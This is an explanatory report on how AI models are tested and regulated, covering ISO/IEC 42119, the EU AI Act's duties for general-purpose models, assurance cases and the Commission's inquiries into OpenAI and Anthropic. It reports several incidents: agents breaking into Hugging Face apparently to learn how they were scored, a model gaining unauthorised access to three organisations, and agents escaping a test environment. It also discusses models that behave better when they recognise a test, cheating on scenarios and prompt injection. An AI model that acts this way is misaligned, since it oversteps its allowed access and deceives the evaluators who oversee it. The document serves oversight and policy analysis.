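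GPT-6.2 Astra's average cheating rate of 0.8% across the 25 scenarios does not establish how often it would cheat on a hospital's tasks, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to study cheating and did not draw them from hospital work. The same average could also result from a rate of 20% in one scenario and zero in the other 24, and the 20% would be the relevant rate for a hospital whose work resembled that one scenario. A low cheating rate also does not imply other kinds of robustness. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

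### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently in a test than in real use if the task contains signs that it is a test, such as an artificial company name, a familiar puzzle or a folder that contains a scoring program. An X-ray classifier cannot treat a test image differently from a patient's image if the files look alike.

The cybersecurity runs provide indirect evidence that models use such clues. An agent that searches the internet for the published solution to its task is treating the task as an exercise that somebody has set before. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Neither finding shows how often models recognise a test without saying so or looking for how it is scored.

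An agent that recognises a test may behave worse or better than it would in real use. It may cheat more because a test has an answer to find, which most real tasks lack, or behave better because the task looks likely to be checked. The second case is more dangerous for a buyer. Suppose a model makes no harmful errors when it takes a task for a test and makes them 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.5%. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use will be 4.5%, nine times as high.

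Increasing the sample from 3,000 runs to 3 million would not reduce this error, only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A tester who knew that the model recognised at most 90% of test runs as tests could multiply the measured rate by ten to get an upper limit on the rate in unrecognised runs. But this would require a reliable way to measure recognition, including recognition that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning.

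Testing under real conditions is a better fix where it is possible. The X-ray manufacturer could run the model on each day's notes at a hospital while doctors continued to write the reports themselves, then compare the two. The model would receive the same input as in later use, so nothing in the input would distinguish the trial from real work. An agent that orders scans is harder to test this way. If its orders are blocked, the missing replies from the ordering system may reveal the test, and if they go through, the trial can harm patients. The manufacturer could start with a few low-risk orders that a doctor approves first, although the agent might then behave well only because a doctor was checking.

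### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

Language models are neural networks, so the Part 3 draft of ISO/IEC 24029 applies to them. But its language examples are speech recognition and sentiment analysis (sorting texts by the opinion they express), where a tester can compare outputs with a correct answer. SC 42, the international AI committee, is dealing with open-ended answers mainly in a separate testing series, ISO/IEC 42119.

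These are the parts that matter most for language models and agents:

| Part | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Final draft, at the approval stage since 6 February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | In preparation since 15 April 2025 |
| 8 | Systems that turn text prompts into text | In preparation since 12 September 2025 |

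All four are technical specifications, which can contain requirements but rank below a full International Standard. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) applies an existing series on software testing to AI and uses a system's risks to decide which tests it needs. Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2* (2026).

Red teaming, the subject of Part 7, means searching for a system's weaknesses as an attacker would. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes guidance on planning, conducting and reporting such exercises for all types of AI. In late August 2026, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed Part 7 as an approved work item, an early stage.

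Part 8 comes closest to the radiology report. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (April 2026) promoted it as the first international standard for testing generative AI. ISO says a working group has prepared a draft, but DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* still listed the project as an approved work item in July.

In its proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, BSI argues that a separate document is needed because generative systems have less bounded and less predictable outputs than other AI, and testers currently assess these systems inconsistently. The document is meant to combine red teaming with benchmarking, in which the tester scores the system against criteria fixed in advance. As with image classifiers, a fair sample of inputs can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, while a deliberate search is better at finding rare failures.

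Compared with the 24029-3 draft, Part 8 would add concepts and procedures for judging free text, along with guidance on interpreting and documenting the results. According to BSI, it will still not directly set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so one manufacturer could follow it with 50 prompts and another with 50,000. Its red teaming covers only attacks through prompts and leaves out data poisoning, one of the threats Article 15 of the AI Act lists.

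The title of Part 8 limits it to systems that turn text into text. That includes the report writer but not an agent that orders scans, which could write a perfect report and still order the wrong scan. Part 7 will apply to agents because it covers every type of AI, but only for red teaming. Singapore has issued its own starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) says the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

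## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models in place of a certificate

The X-ray manufacturer may need a notified body's certificate for a device that contains a language model, but the model's developer needs none for the model itself. The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. An AI system is a product with a use, such as labelling X-rays, and Article 15 requires robustness only of high-risk systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. Its developer must document it and, if it is among the most capable models, manage the large-scale risks it creates. These rules do not require the developer to show that the model's answers stay the same when a user makes a typing error.

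### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The company must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

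Annex XII lists the minimum information that providers must give companies that build on their model, including its intended tasks, architecture, maximum input size and type of training data. The list does not include robustness results, so the X-ray manufacturer could receive complete documentation without learning how often the model's reports change when a doctor rewords a note.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute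 website. Each company must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Adversarial testing under Article 55 is meant to find systemic risks, which is a narrower purpose than that of a product robustness test. A tester who tricks the model into giving instructions for a weapon has found a systemic risk, but one who gets the opposite diagnosis by adding a comma to a doctor's note probably has not, even though a hospital would care more about the diagnostic error.

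### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

Article 55 states these duties in a few lines, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI were also among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties, but non-signatories must demonstrate compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes.

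Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard. Recital 41, one of the introductory explanations in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had described the Code as offering that presumption in July 2025. A signatory may still rely on the Code to show how it complies, because the Commission assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025. But the Commission's AI Office can find that following the Code was not enough, and the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

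### What a model report contains

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, its intended behaviour and the differences between its versions. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations and explains how the testers scored them and tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It also lists the safety measures and their limitations.

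The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, much as the X-ray manufacturer chooses its own failure rate. For each main type of risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One level might be the ability to break into a small company's network without help. The developer must add a safety margin for errors in its assessment, such as tests that underestimated the model's capabilities, but the Code does not specify the size of the margin.

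The robustness requirements apply mainly to the safety measures, which must withstand attempts to bypass them or remove them by further training. If a filter blocks questions about weapons, the developer needs evidence that users cannot easily get round it. The report does not have to show how stable the model's ordinary answers are.

The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help it understand the test but are too few to check the scoring. If the developer had scored 5% of the runs wrongly, five samples would have a 23% chance of including a wrongly scored run. The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, and would need 59 in total to raise that chance to 95%.

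A signatory can release a model without waiting for approval. It normally submits the report by the time of release, but if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, it can submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. People could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the complete evaluation results. The signatory must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

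After a serious incident, the developer has much less time. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

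### Who evaluates the model from outside

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory can skip this assessment only if the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed it, or if the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The signatory must justify the exception in its report.

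These evaluators may get better access than a notified body, which can demand the X-ray network's weights only as a last resort. The evaluators can receive the model's gradients, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety measures. They could use the gradients to design an attack specific to that model.

The developer of a general-purpose model chooses its independent external evaluators, and no public authority designates these evaluators. They do not issue a certificate or decide whether the developer may release the model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

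After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similar in safety to an existing one. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A research group could therefore publish an unwelcome result about a model already in use, whereas a notified body's file is confidential.

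### Written justifications and assurance cases

The central part of the model report is a detailed justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable. It resembles an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers use assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, where they are usually called "safety cases".

An assurance case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones that someone can check. For the radiology report writer, the main claim might be that at most one report in 1,000 misleads a doctor about a collapsed lung. It could depend on these claims:

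- The test notes resemble those from the hospitals that will use the device.
- The radiologists who graded the reports can recognise a misleading one.
- The test included at least 3,000 independent notes and produced no misleading reports.
- The device contains the same model version, with the same settings, as the test.

A reviewer who doubts the second claim can see that the test result depends on it. The Code does not require this structure, so a developer could write a long justification in which a weak assumption is easy to miss. But it does require the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and stating them in advance makes them harder to ignore later. For example, an argument that a model cannot attack other computers might fail once the model has internet access.

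The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. The best-known example of this problem is a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious dangers.

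A developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to accept its own argument that the model is safe enough. External evaluators and open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour reduce this problem. A developer could go further and pay a separate team to argue that the model is too dangerous to release, then send both arguments to the AI Office.

### Building a high-risk system on another company's model

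If the X-ray manufacturer licenses the language model from another company, the manufacturer is still the provider of the device, so it must demonstrate the robustness of the whole product, including the written reports. The developer's model report covers systemic risks, so it does not demonstrate this robustness. The manufacturer may not be able to read the full model report either, because it goes to the AI Office and the developer has to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

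Article 25(4) requires the manufacturer and the developer to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. A company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate with that company.

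| | X-ray manufacturer adds a model to its device | Recruitment agency turns a chatbot into a ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who must demonstrate robustness | The manufacturer | The agency |
| What the supplier must provide | Whatever assistance the manufacturer needs to comply, as specified in the agreement | Where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
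| Whether the supplier can exclude high-risk use | Article 25(4) contains no exclusion | Yes, by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one |

One clear statement can therefore release the chatbot's provider from the duty to cooperate. If the agency ignores the statement, it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it has to prove robustness without documents or special access from the chatbot's provider. It could measure how often the ranking changes when an applicant rewords a CV, but it might not learn about failures the chatbot's provider had already found.

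The developer cannot use the exclusion in the X-ray manufacturer's case, but Article 25(4) doesn't oblige the developer to accept the manufacturer as a customer. A developer that doesn't want the extra work can prohibit medical use in its licence or decline to sign the agreement. A small manufacturer may have little power to negotiate with one of the few companies that make the most capable models.

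The terms of the agreement also affect what a notified body can examine. A manufacturer that can use the model only over the internet does not have the weights to hand over, so the agreement would need to let the notified body, or an evaluator it trusts, inspect the model at the developer's premises.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, avoids this difficulty. The manufacturer can keep one version indefinitely and run any attack on it. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, so the duty to make an agreement remains. It is unclear how a manufacturer would get an agreement from a developer that only published its weights.

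Article 25 takes effect with the other requirements for high-risk systems, in August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, the manufacturer has to rely on the documentation that Article 53 requires and on whatever else it can negotiate.

### When the developer updates the model

An update to the model leaves the manufacturer without direct evidence about the new version, even if the developer's own tests show an improvement.

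The developer's duties to the AI Office do not solve this problem. Under the Code, the developer must carry out a new risk assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the justification in the model report. An update that made the model omit the word "no" more often in radiology reports might not require a new assessment, even though a slight improvement in chemistry might.

If a radiologist needs two minutes to grade each report, repeating a test on 3,000 notes takes 100 hours of grading. The manufacturer could instead run both versions on the same notes and ask radiologists to grade only the reports whose meaning has changed. If 10% had changed, grading would take 10 hours. But someone, or another program, would first have to decide which differences in wording affect the meaning.

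The agreement with the developer should therefore guarantee advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version during testing. Otherwise, the developer could replace the model without warning, leaving the hospital with a device that no longer matches its technical documentation.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability and order a company to withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers let the Commission intervene after a problem, but they don't require a developer to obtain a certificate before release.

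The number of specialists may limit how often the Commission can test models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no minimum number of staff.

The AI Office also supervises certain AI systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from its corporate group. In these cases, it can inspect business premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could have to pay €500,000 for each day it refused an inspection.

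The AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of such systems before sale, which a notified body carries out at the provider's expense. This responsibility will probably cover few products, because it excludes those in Annex I and leaves only biometric systems. If the X-ray manufacturer developed its own general-purpose model, its device would still go through the procedure in medical device law.

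### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Soares writes that OpenAI had also failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

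In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings and said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

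The legal dispute is whether the Act covers what happened during the tests. Article 2(8), in the version published by Osborne Clarke, excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's release, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. On this view, the AI Office cannot easily use its powers over a model that is not yet on the market.

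The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Code supports this reading, because signatories recognise that they should manage risks before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot remove an exclusion from the Act. Article 55 supports the Commission's view more strongly, because it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its use.

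The answer may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model it had already released, the words "prior to" would give it much less protection. For an unreleased model, the Commission could point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach real systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape from a closed test fits that definition poorly.

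The Commission has a simpler case once a developer releases the model. It can ask whether the developer considered the incident when it judged the model's risks acceptable, and whether it changed its safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem. He also warned that a company can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another.
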